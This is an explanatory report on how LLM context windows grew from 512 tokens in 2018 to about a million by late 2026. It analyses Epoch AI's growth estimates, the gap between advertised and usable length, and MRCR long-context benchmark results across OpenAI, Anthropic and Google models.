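# How fast context windows have grown, and whether the growth will continue

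## What a context window is and how its growth is measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account as it does so. To help with a contract, a code base or last month's correspondence, the model needs that material in its window, because otherwise it has only what it learned in training. Windows grew from 512 tokens in 2018 to about a million in 2024, and the leading laboratories' main models were still at about a million in late 2026.

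### Tokens, input and output

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, as OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is four characters or three quarters of a word per token. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 words per hundred tokens.

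These are only averages, and they can change over time, because each developer chooses how its models split text into tokens and can change the method. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its method with Claude Opus 4.7. A million tokens now holds roughly 555,000 words, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, compared with about 750,000 before. The advertised window stayed at a million tokens, so a chart drawn in tokens doesn't show that the amount of English that fits inside it shrank by about a quarter.

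Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model. Everything in a request counts toward the window: the developer's standing instructions, the whole conversation so far, attached documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the tools' results. The model's answer also counts, as does any reasoning it generates first. A long conversation gradually fills the window because each new request includes the earlier turns. If the input alone is too long for the window, Anthropic's system rejects the request.

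Developers also limit how much a model can generate in one response, and this output limit is much smaller than the context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Reasoning that the user never sees counts toward the output limit. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* instead lists separate limits of 1,048,576 tokens for input and 65,536 for output, with no combined total. Both models can be described as having one-million-token windows, but the Gemini model's input limit is about 14% higher. That difference matters little when windows grow tenfold, but it can create or erase a small lead between two rivals.

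### Attention and the KV cache

Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, which lets it connect a pronoun on page 90 to a name on page 2. In full attention, the model relates each token to every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives the number of relationships as n² for n tokens. Counting only earlier tokens roughly halves that number, but ten times as much text still means about a hundred times as many pairs.

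The KV cache lets a model avoid redoing this work for every new word. The model computes a key and a value for each token. It uses the key to calculate how relevant that token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information passed on to them. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes how serving software keeps these keys and values and adds to them as the answer grows. According to *MosaicKV* (2026), the cache holds keys and values for every attention layer and sits in the AI chip's own memory, where access is fastest.

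Unlike the number of pairs, the cache grows only in proportion to the text, so doubling the tokens doubles the cache. Designers have found several ways to store less per token. The three that *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) examines all reduce the memory a long window needs, but that memory still grows in proportion to the window's length.

### How much fits

The table converts three window sizes into familiar material. The prose column uses OpenAI's estimate of three quarters of a word per token and a range of 250 to 500 words per page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The figures for code are ranges because Epoch assumes 10 tokens per line, while Google's *Long context* assumes full lines of 80 characters and gives 50,000 lines per million tokens, or 20 tokens per line. The video columns follow Google's *Video understanding*, which gives about 100 tokens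 per second of video by default and about 300 at high resolution.

| Tokens | English prose | Computer code | Video, default | Video, high resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 words, 1.5 to 3 pages | 50 to 100 lines | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 100,000 | 75,000 words, 150 to 300 pages | 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 17 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 words, 1,500 to 3,000 pages | 50,000 to 100,000 lines | 2 hours 47 minutes | 56 minutes |

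Google equates a million tokens with eight average-length English novels, so 100,000 tokens is slightly less than one novel. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages, which is within the range above. Anthropic's newer method of splitting text into tokens lowers the last entry for prose to 555,000 words.

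Whether a context window counts as "long" depends a good deal on what a user wants to put in it. A million tokens holds a lot of text but not much video. Eight hours of video at Google's default rate would take nearly three million tokens. Audio takes fewer tokens, so a million holds between eight and nine hours of it at Google's rate of 32 tokens per second. Transcripts take fewer still, and Google fits those of more than 200 podcast episodes into a million tokens.

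### Growth factor and doubling time

The simplest measure of growth takes two lengths and the time between them. If the window is L₁ tokens at the first date and L₂ tokens t years later, the growth factor per year is

g = (L₂ / L₁)^(1/t)

and the doubling time, in years, is

ln 2 / ln g.

As an invented example, suppose the longest window on the market grows from 10,000 tokens to 640,000 in three years. The ratio is 64, and its cube root is 4, so the annual growth factor g is 4. The doubling time is 0.693 / 1.386, or half a year. As a check, six doublings over three years turn 10,000 into 640,000.

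If nobody releases a longer window for another three years, the ratio measured from the original start is still 64, but t is now 6, so the growth factor falls to 2 and the doubling time rises to a year. But the window quadrupled annually for three years and then stayed the same length, with a growth factor of 1 and no doubling time, so it did not grow by a factor of 2 in any single year. A growth figure is close to meaningless without its start and end dates, especially when growth has recently slowed.

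A growth rate calculated from two endpoints also depends heavily on those two releases. Epoch avoids this by starting from 123 models, keeping those whose window was among the ten longest at release, and fitting a line to the logarithm of window length against release date. The slope gives the growth factor, which was about 30x a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025, with a 90% interval from 10x to 50x. The interval is narrower when expressed in doubling times, from a little over two months to a little under four.

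Epoch's data begin in May 2023, so the first ten models qualify automatically under the ten-longest rule, however short their windows. Llama 2, with 4,000 tokens, counts as a frontier model in July 2023, one week after Claude 2 came out with 100,000. Such short early entries lower the left end of the line and probably make the slope steeper than the record alone would.

### Whose window, and how much of it works

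People use the term "context window" for at least three different data series, so two people can report opposite things about the same year and both be right.

**The longest advertised window** is the largest context window any developer publishes for any model. In Epoch's data, Meta set the record in April 2025 with Llama 4 Scout, at 10 million tokens. This measure rises in jumps because a single release can set a new record, whether or not anyone ever fills the window. It excludes lengths that laboratories reach only in their own tests. For example, Google's *What is a long context window?*, from 2024, reports 10 million tokens in internal research, a year before Meta advertised the same length.

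**The flagship window** is the context window of the main general-purpose models that the leading laboratories sell. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for its top model, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's most capable one. A laboratory has to offer this window to all its customers at a speed and price they will accept, which is much harder than publishing a record. The flagship window can therefore stay flat while the record rises, and it can even fall. Google's fell from 2 million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 to 1 million with Gemini 2.5 Pro a year later. Deciding which model is the flagship also takes some judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with a million tokens and, two days later, o3 with 200,000, so its point on the chart changes by a factor of five depending on which model is counted.

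**The typical window** is what a user gets from an ordinary model, including small, cheap and freely downloadable ones. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025 the most common figure in Epoch's table was about 130,000 tokens, and Scout's 10 million did not change that. Its growth depends on how fast methods and hardware spread from the leading models to the rest, so it can continue after the flagships' windows stop growing. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a window of 200,000 tokens, while the larger models had a million. By November its successor, Haiku 5.5, also had a million, a fivefold increase over a period when the flagship's window did not change.

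All three series record how much input a system will accept. They don't measure usable length, which is the input length up to which a model still does a stated task at a stated accuracy. Epoch measures usable length as the "80% length", the input length at which a model's accuracy is estimated to fall to 80% on two tests, one of story comprehension and one of finding the right passage in a long conversation. Epoch estimates an 80% length of 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has an advertised context window of 10 million tokens.

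Scout is an extreme case, but accuracy generally declines as the input grows. Anthropic's engineers describe "a performance gradient rather than a hard cliff". They attribute this partly to the number of relationships a model has to capture, and partly to training data in which short sequences are more common than long ones. Because the decline is gradual, a model's usable length depends on the task and on how much accuracy one requires. Google says its models find a single fact in a long input with up to 99% accuracy in many cases, but do worse when there are several facts to find. The same model can therefore have a longer usable length for looking up one clause than for comparing twenty.

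Better training can raise usable length without changing the window. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a million-token window in both its May and June 2025 versions, but Epoch's estimate of its 80% length rose from about 26,000 tokens to about 877,000. The second estimate is shaky because one of the two tests stops at 192,000 tokens, so Epoch had to extrapolate. Developers also sometimes publish a longer window without making the model any better at using it, which raises the record but not the usable length.

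### The question

Context windows may keep growing past a million tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* argues that even a fraction of the past growth rate would have large effects soon, partly because a model that could keep a long work history in its window might learn from its own mistakes. Growth may instead stop near the present level if memory, cost or a shortage of long training material gets in the way. Or window length may stop mattering much. Developers already get around the limit with compaction, in which a model replaces a long history with a shorter summary, and future models may store what they learn outside the window.

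## How fast advertised windows have grown since 2018

Advertised windows doubled about every year and a half until late 2022, then grew about thirtyfold in eleven months. Since early 2024, the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have converged on a million tokens, and none now offers more.

### The record

The table gives the month in which each developer launched or announced a window, even if only some customers could use it at first.

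| Date | Model | Advertised window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | 512 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1,024 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2,048 |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 4,096 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8,192, or 32,768 in a longer version |
| May 2023 | Claude (Anthropic) | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1,000,000 |
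| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2,000,000 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10,000,000 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,048,576 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000 |

Epoch AI lists the same sizes, rounded, for models from 2023 to 2025, but often gives later dates because it tends to date a specific version of a model rather than its launch. For example, it dates GPT-4 to 13 June 2023, three months after OpenAI released it. Such differences can substantially change a growth rate measured over one or two years, though they have little effect over eight.

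The figures for late 2026 come from the developers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a million tokens in September and kept that limit for Fable 5.2. Google has since added two more large models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. AI Toolbox (2026), a guide from a company that sells add-ons for AI chat services, lists both at 1,048,576.

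### Growth by period

Applying the growth-factor formula to these dates gives very different answers for different stretches of the record.

| Period | Series | From | To | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to November 2022 | Flagship | 512 | 4,096 | 1.6x |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | Longest advertised | 32,768 | 1,000,000 | 40x |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | Longest advertised | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 7.6x |
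| February 2024 to December 2026 | Longest flagship | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | 1.0x |
| June 2018 to December 2026 | Flagship | 512 | 1,050,000 | 2.5x |
| June 2018 to December 2026 | Longest advertised | 512 | 10,000,000 | 3.2x |

Growth was slow at first. OpenAI doubled the window with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-3.5, and those three doublings took nearly four and a half years.

The 40x annual rate for 2023 depends heavily on the starting model. The window grew by a factor of about 31 between the longer version of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the two launched only eleven months apart, so the annual rate is higher. Starting from GPT-3.5 in November 2022 raises the rate to about 94x, because it includes the eightfold jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Starting from Claude's 100,000 tokens in May 2023 lowers it to about 20x. All three calculations end with Gemini 1.5 Pro and cover much the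 same burst of growth, so it is safer to say that the longest window went from 4,096 tokens to a million in under fifteen months than to quote an annual rate.

The end date of that period also depends on who had access. Google first offered the million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to a limited group of customers, while the standard version took 128,000 tokens. Counting only windows available to every customer would put the million-token window a few months later and give a lower growth rate.

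The averages over the whole span are much less sensitive to such choices. Llama 4 Scout's window is about ten times as long as those of today's flagships, but using it instead raises the average only from 2.5x to 3.2x a year, because the calculation spreads the difference over eight and a half years. If a new model doubled Scout's record tomorrow, the average would be only about 3.5x.

But a stable average can be a poor guide to current growth. Flagship windows did not grow at 2.5x a year in any of the periods above. Their average growth was 3.8x a year up to February 2024, and it has fallen since then because the window has not grown. Another flat year would lower it to about 2.2x. Extending the 2.5x average into 2027 therefore assumes that growth will restart.

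### Where 30x a year comes from

In mid-2025, Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of growth in context windows, about 30x a year. This is far above either long-run average and well above the growth of the record window over the same two years.

The group took window sizes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and release dates from its own database. Its 123 entries run from PaLM 2 in May 2023 to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and 38 of them were among the ten longest at release. To those 38 the group fitted the line

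log₁₀ L = a + b·t

where L is the window in tokens and t is the release date in years. Each year adds b to the logarithm, so it multiplies the window by 10^b. A growth factor of 30x corresponds to a b of about 1.48.

The line has an R² of 0.76, so it accounts for 76% of the variation in log length among the selected models. To estimate the uncertainty, the group drew 1,000 random samples from those models, allowing repeats, and fitted a new line to each. The 90% interval of 10x to 50x comes from those lines.

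Neither statistic can show whether growth was slowing. A straight line can fit data fairly well even if they rise steeply and then flatten, especially when most of the points come from the steep part. The interval is also probably too narrow, because resampling treats each release as independent evidence, even though nine of the last thirteen selected entries are Google models, several of them versions of one another.

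### Testing the estimate

Refitting the line to Epoch AI's published table gives growth of 26x a year, with the same R² of 0.76. That is close enough to 30x to use as a baseline for changing one choice at a time.

| Entries in the fit | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| The 38 that Epoch selected | 26x |
| The same, without the first ten | 33x |
| The same, without Llama 4 Scout | 23x |
| The same, plus models that tied for a place in the top ten | 13x |
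| Selected entries from 29 February 2024 on | 15x |
| Selected entries from 23 May 2024 on | 3.4x |
| Selected entries from 23 May 2024 on, without Scout | 1.3x |

Leaving out the first ten models, which qualified automatically however short their windows, raises the estimate from 26x to 33x. The ten include Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, with windows of 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, so leaving them out removes long windows as well as short ones. The models that came next also had mostly short windows. Between late November 2023 and late February 2024, seven models with 32,000-token windows made the top ten, when Claude 2.1 already offered six times as much.

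The first ten don't cause the result, but the top-ten rule still strongly affects it. Early on, the rule included nearly every model on the market, but by 2025 it included only those with the longest windows. The line therefore starts among ordinary models and ends among the leaders, so its slope reflects ordinary models catching up as well as growth in the record window length.

The treatment of ties also raises the estimate. After 5 February 2025 the table contained ten models with at least a million tokens, so another model with exactly a million no longer counted as one of the ten longest. Twelve more such entries followed by June, including versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and the selection excluded them all. Scout was the only later model to qualify. The selection therefore omitted a run of releases at the same length, which is what a levelling-off looks like. Including every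 model that tied for a place in the top ten, at any length, adds 37 entries and halves the estimate to 13x.

The longest window alone grew at a similar rate, though that rate also depends on the starting point. In Epoch's table, the longest window grew by 44x a year from PaLM 2 (8,000 tokens, May 2023) to Scout. Starting from Claude 2, released eight weeks after PaLM 2, lowers that to 14x. PaLM 2 is a poor starting point because GPT-4 and the first Claude already had longer windows when it appeared. From the launch of Claude's 100,000-token window on 11 May 2023, the longest window grew by about 11x a year.

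The start date matters more than any of this. For entries from 23 May 2024 on, when the million-token Gemini models enter the table, growth was only 3.4x a year, or 1.3x without Scout. A fit to a dozen points is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the fact that Google offered 2 million tokens in May 2024 and no model in the table except Scout exceeded that in the following year.

The 30x figure is a fair description of how fast the leading group of models went from windows of tens of thousands of tokens to a million, but it was already a poor description of current growth when it was published. If flagship windows had grown 30x a year since February 2024, they would now hold nearly 14 billion tokens.

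### The levelling-off at a million

The longest advertised window among flagship models has been flat since February 2024. For most of that time Google had the longest window, and the other two laboratories were still catching up.

Epoch AI lists a window of 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in November 2023 and still lists that size for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic made a million tokens generally available. According to *Context Drought*, a Latent Space newsletter article from that week, the company also dropped its extra charge for long inputs and made the longer window the default for some subscribers to Claude Opus 4.6. Even after Claude Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic offered a million tokens on only three models and 200,000 or a little more on the rest, which were smaller or older.

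OpenAI reached a million tokens with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but its later flagships had shorter windows. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had 400,000 tokens. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* presented this as an expansion that would spare development teams from splitting up large code bases. *Azure OpenAI (Foundry)*, a developer's compilation of model limits, lists 400,000 for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and 1,050,000 for GPT-5.4 on 5 March, a week before Anthropic's announcement.

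After February 2024, OpenAI's window grew from 128,000 tokens to 1,050,000 in a little over two years, or about 2.8x a year. Anthropic's grew from 200,000 to a million, or about 2.2x a year. The Latent Space article says that windows have been stuck at a million for two years, but also that they grew just under tenfold in that time. This apparent contradiction probably arises because Google's window did not grow while OpenAI's grew roughly eightfold.

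The catching-up ended in March 2026. Since then, OpenAI's window has stayed the same from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's has also stayed at a million tokens, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2. This nine-month pause is shorter than an earlier one at OpenAI. GPT-3's window remained the largest among the company's flagships for two and a half years before GPT-3.5 doubled it, and the steepest growth in the record came soon afterwards.

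Developers have recently returned to windows of a million tokens after advertising larger ones. Google replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted 2 million tokens, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted half as many. Meta made a larger reduction. It advertised 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, but its reasoning model Muse Spark 1.3, which Google Cloud began to offer in September 2026, accepts a million. Both companies evidently knew how to build a system that accepts more. Their choice not to offer larger windows in these later models suggests that the extra length cost too much, worked too badly or attracted too few customers, though window sizes alone aren't enough to determine which.

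### A million tokens on more models

While the flagships' windows stayed the same size, million-token windows became more common among other models. In Epoch AI's table, none of the 14 entries from 2023 had one, compared with 7 of 59 (12%) from 2024 and 16 of 50 (32%) from the first half of 2025.

These shares overstate the spread a little, because the table lists some models several times. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for four of the sixteen entries. Counting each model name once gives 11 of 40 for the first half of 2025, or 28%, which is still more than twice the previous year's share. Google made six of the seven entries in 2024 and eleven of the sixteen in 2025, and OpenAI and Meta made the other five in 2025. So a large part of the increase came from Google putting the same window on more of its products.

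By late 2026, million-token windows were no longer limited to flagship models. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model that Google Cloud added in October, also had them. According to AI Toolbox, every current Gemini model that Google sold to developers had a window of about a million tokens, including the cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The spread has been uneven, though. OpenAI's smallest model of April 2025, GPT-4.1 nano, had a window of a million tokens, while its March 2026 counterpart, GPT-5.4 nano, had 400,000, according to *Azure OpenAI (Foundry)*. Latent Space describes a model small enough to run on a home computer, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, that takes 262,144 tokens and can be extended to over a million. Its standard window is about twice the most common one in Epoch's table a year earlier.

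Users of a chat app may also get a much smaller window than the model supports. AI Toolbox reports that Google's Gemini app offers 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan and a million on the two more expensive ones. A free user in 2026 therefore has about the same window as a customer with the longer version of GPT-4 had in March 2023.

### Output limits

The amount a model can write in one response has also grown, at least at Google. This affects demand for longer windows because output counts toward the window too.

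| Date | Model | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8,192 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65,536 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 192,000 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 65,536 |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65,536 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65,536 by default, up to 1,048,576 on request |

The limits for the two oldest models come from Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* and Google's page on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The eightfold rise between them took seven weeks, although it compares a fast, cheap model with a larger one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes a system that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, which may be why its limit was three times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It remained an exception, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* gives a limit of 64K, or 65,536 tokens, and so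 does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from nine months later.

Gemini 4 Argon then raised the maximum output sixteenfold, from 65,536 tokens to 1,048,576. Google Cloud confirms the higher figure but says developers can reach it only by using "continuation tokens", which let a program ask the model to carry on where it stopped. These work only in a preliminary version of Google's programming interface. Without them, a single reply is still limited to 65,536 tokens, according to AI Toolbox, so Google's default output limit has not changed since March 2025.

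The new maximum doesn't make the window longer, either. Argon has one limit for input and output together, so a response of a million tokens leaves almost no room for a document. Gemini 3 Pro had separate limits for the two. If a developer could fill both, the total was 1,114,112 tokens, about 6% more than Argon's combined limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not followed. When OpenAI raised its window from 400,000 tokens to 1,050,000 in March 2026, it kept the output limit at 128,000. The entire increase went to input, whose maximum rose from 272,000 tokens to 922,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still has the 128,000-token output limit, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the same one.

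## How fast the length models can use has grown

Usable length has grown much faster than the advertised window since late 2024. On one hard retrieval test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stays accurate almost to the end of its million-token window. Google's models lose much more accuracy over the same length. For every model, usable length is probably shorter when the task requires combining scattered passages or recognising a relevant passage that shares no words with the question.

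### Three kinds of test

In the simplest test, called a needle in a haystack, an evaluator puts one sentence in a long document about something else and tells the model to find it. Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, objects that this mostly checks direct word matching. A model can score almost perfectly and still struggle when the question and the answer are worded differently.

MRCR makes retrieval harder by adding near-duplicates. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and it must reproduce one particular reply. For example, the conversation might contain eight poems on one subject, and the model must reproduce the fourth. Each of these similar replies is called a "needle", so a two-needle test has one distractor and an eight-needle test has seven. A model that finds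 all the poems but can't tell their order would guess correctly half the time with two needles, but only one time in eight with eight.

Fiction.liveBench tests whether a model understands a story. A character's behaviour in one chapter can depend on what that character learned in another, so the model may have to find both passages and work out how they are related.

Harder tests give shorter usable lengths partly because errors compound across steps. If a task has k steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^k. To reach 80%, it needs p = 0.80 for a one-step task but about 0.95 for a four-step task. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 100% at 1,000 tokens and falls by five percentage points with every tenfold increase in length. The model then achieves at least 80% on the one-step task up to 10 million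 tokens, but on the four-step task only up to about 12,000.

Real models don't follow such a simple rule, but they score much lower on hard tests than on easy ones. CodingFleet, a company that sells access to many AI models, compiled results from needle tests at a million tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think's score fell from 99% with one needle to 89% with eight, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 78% to 41%.

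### How Epoch calculates the 80% length

Epoch AI's 80% length reduces a model's scores at many input lengths to one number. For each model and each test, Epoch fits a straight line

A = a − b·log₁₀ L

where A is accuracy in percent, L is the input length in tokens and b is the number of points lost each time the input grows tenfold. Setting A to 80 gives

L₈₀ = 10^((a − 80)/b).

For a hypothetical model that scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and 75% at 100,000, b is 10 and a is 125. The 80% length is then 10^4.5, or about 32,000 tokens. On average, a straight line accounts for 79% of the variation in a model's accuracy, although it predicts impossible scores at very short lengths (above 100%) and very long ones (below zero).

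The two tests are Fiction.liveBench and MRCR with two needles, and Epoch averages the lengths from each. It had Fiction.liveBench scores for 37 models and MRCR scores for 49, but only 30 models had both. For the 26 models missing one score, Epoch estimated the missing length from the other test, using the relationship between the two tests among those 30 models. That relationship is fairly weak, with an R² of 0.37, so almost half the models have a final figure based partly on a rough estimate.

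If Epoch used an ordinary mean, averaging also favours the longer of the two lengths. A model with 10,000 tokens on one test and a million on the other would get 505,000, even though it falls below 80% on the first test at about 10,000 tokens. A geometric mean would give 100,000.

### What the 80% lengths show

The table compares some of the resulting lengths with the windows that developers advertised.

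| Release | Model | Advertised window (tokens) | 80% length (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 200,000 | 19,614 | 10% |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

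The advertised window was a poor guide to usable length. The 80% length of OpenAI's o3 was about fifty times that of GPT-4.1, even though o3 had a much shorter window. GPT-4.1 was the median of the 51 models for which Epoch gives a figure, so half of them dropped below 80% within about 1,800 words. Only four had an 80% length above 100,000 tokens.

Reasoning before answering seems to explain much of the difference. Four models appear twice in Epoch's table, once with a suffix that apparently marks an 8,000-token allowance for reasoning. The allowance raised the 80% length from 2,530 tokens to 10,562 for Claude Opus 4, and from 18,442 to 141,892 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the length grew about fivefold. None of the four got a longer window. This fits Epoch AI's argument elsewhere that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has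 already made models much better at using their contexts.

### Why the growth rate is so uncertain

Epoch reports that the top models' 80% length rose by over 250x in nine months, but the record in its table rose by 128x, from 6,855 tokens to 876,930. The 250x figure probably comes from the line Epoch fitted to the leading models, which rises by about 260x between the same two dates.

That line implies growth of 3,000x a year, or a doubling about every month. Epoch gives a 90% interval of 200x to 20,000x and cautions that the rate is hard to estimate precisely, because the data cover less than a year and few models had reached six-digit lengths. Even the bottom of the interval is well above Epoch's estimate of 30x a year for advertised windows.

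Refitting the line to the 30 models Epoch selected gives growth of 2,900x a year, but small changes to the selection change the estimate a lot. Removing the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro lowers it to 1,500x. Removing the two weakest entries instead, at 57 and 76 tokens, lowers it to 1,100x. Those two models counted as leading models automatically because they were among the first ten in the data. Removing all of the first ten raises the estimate to about 200,000x, ten times the upper end of Epoch's interval.

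The 80% length also varied widely between successive versions of a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 122,505 tokens in March 2025, 13,643 in April, 25,747 in May and 876,930 in June. That is a ninefold drop followed by a more than sixtyfold rise in under three months. The March and April entries carry the same version date in their names, so they may well be the same model, and some of the variation may come from the measurement rather than from changes to the model.

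The formula shows how this can happen. If an evaluation gives a model e points too many at every length, its 80% length is too long by a factor of 10^(e/b), where b is the number of points the model loses with each tenfold increase in length. An error of five points makes the result about three times too long for a model that loses ten points per tenfold increase, and ten times too long for a better model that loses only five. The measure therefore becomes less reliable as models improve, which is a serious weakness in a measure of progress.

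The June figure relies on extrapolation and reflects only the easiest version of MRCR, which has two needles. With eight needles, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of its 80% length with two needles.

Growth at 3,000x a year couldn't have lasted, because usable length can't exceed the window. At that rate, usable length would have grown from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 6,855 tokens to a million in less than eight months. Most of what Epoch measured was models getting better at using windows that developers had already built.

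### Eight needles at a million tokens

The two-needle test soon became too easy at moderate lengths. LLM Stats lists GPT-5's score as 95.2% at 128,000 tokens. Developers now mostly report a revised version, MRCR v2, with eight needles, and several have published results for lengths up to a million tokens.

In early 2026, models with million-token windows differed widely in how well they could use them. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76% at a million tokens, compared with 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs from 512,000 tokens to a million. Latent Space reports 78.3% for Opus 4.6, which observers at the time called a new high.

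The survey also explains why GPT-5.2 had looked so strong. The model scored 98.2% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and OpenAI published results only for inputs up to 256,000 tokens. The steep part of the decline became visible only when OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on longer inputs.

The next table shows scores for OpenAI's models through 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. CodingFleet compiled the scores for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 from OpenAI's announcements, and OpenAI gives the other two models' scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. A dash marks a range without a score.

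| Model | 128K to 256K | 256K to 512K | 512K to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |

GPT-5.5 came out a month after GPT-5.4 and scored twice as high in the longest range. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, it scored 83.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 86.0%, so the gain was specific to longer inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol then improved in the middle range but not the longest, and Astra scored nearly perfectly in both.

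These results allow a rough update of Epoch's measure for the harder test. In June 2025, the leading model on Epoch's measure scored above 80% with eight needles only at 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 did so up to about 128,000 tokens in March 2026, GPT-5.5 up to about 512,000 in April, and GPT-6 Astra up to a million in September. That is seven doublings in fifteen months, or growth of about 50x a year. The figure is approximate because the early result comes from a different evaluator and an earlier version of the test. It may also be too low, because Astra still scored far above 80% at the longest length tested.

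Growth of 50x a year is much slower than 3,000x, but it was measured on a task that is harder to pass by luck, and it happened while the flagship window stayed at about a million tokens. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, thinks OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the field's ongoing problems, which seems about right for this kind of retrieval at this length.

### Falls between versions and gaps between laboratories

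Progress at Anthropic was less steady. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 76% at a million tokens, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%. According to CodingFleet, Anthropic attributes the drop to a deliberate change that makes the model decline to answer when information is missing instead of making something up. But in MRCR the requested passage is always in the conversation, so if refusals caused the drop, Opus 4.7 must often have failed to find text that was there.

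Anthropic's change to how its models split text into tokens may have contributed, because a conversation that OpenAI counts as 900,000 tokens might no longer fit into Claude's window. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.7 scored only 59.2% on conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, which all fit.

Google's models lose a lot of accuracy at full context length, though they are improving. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports results on the company's own version of the eight-needle test.

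| Model | Average up to 128K | At 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% | 54.0% |

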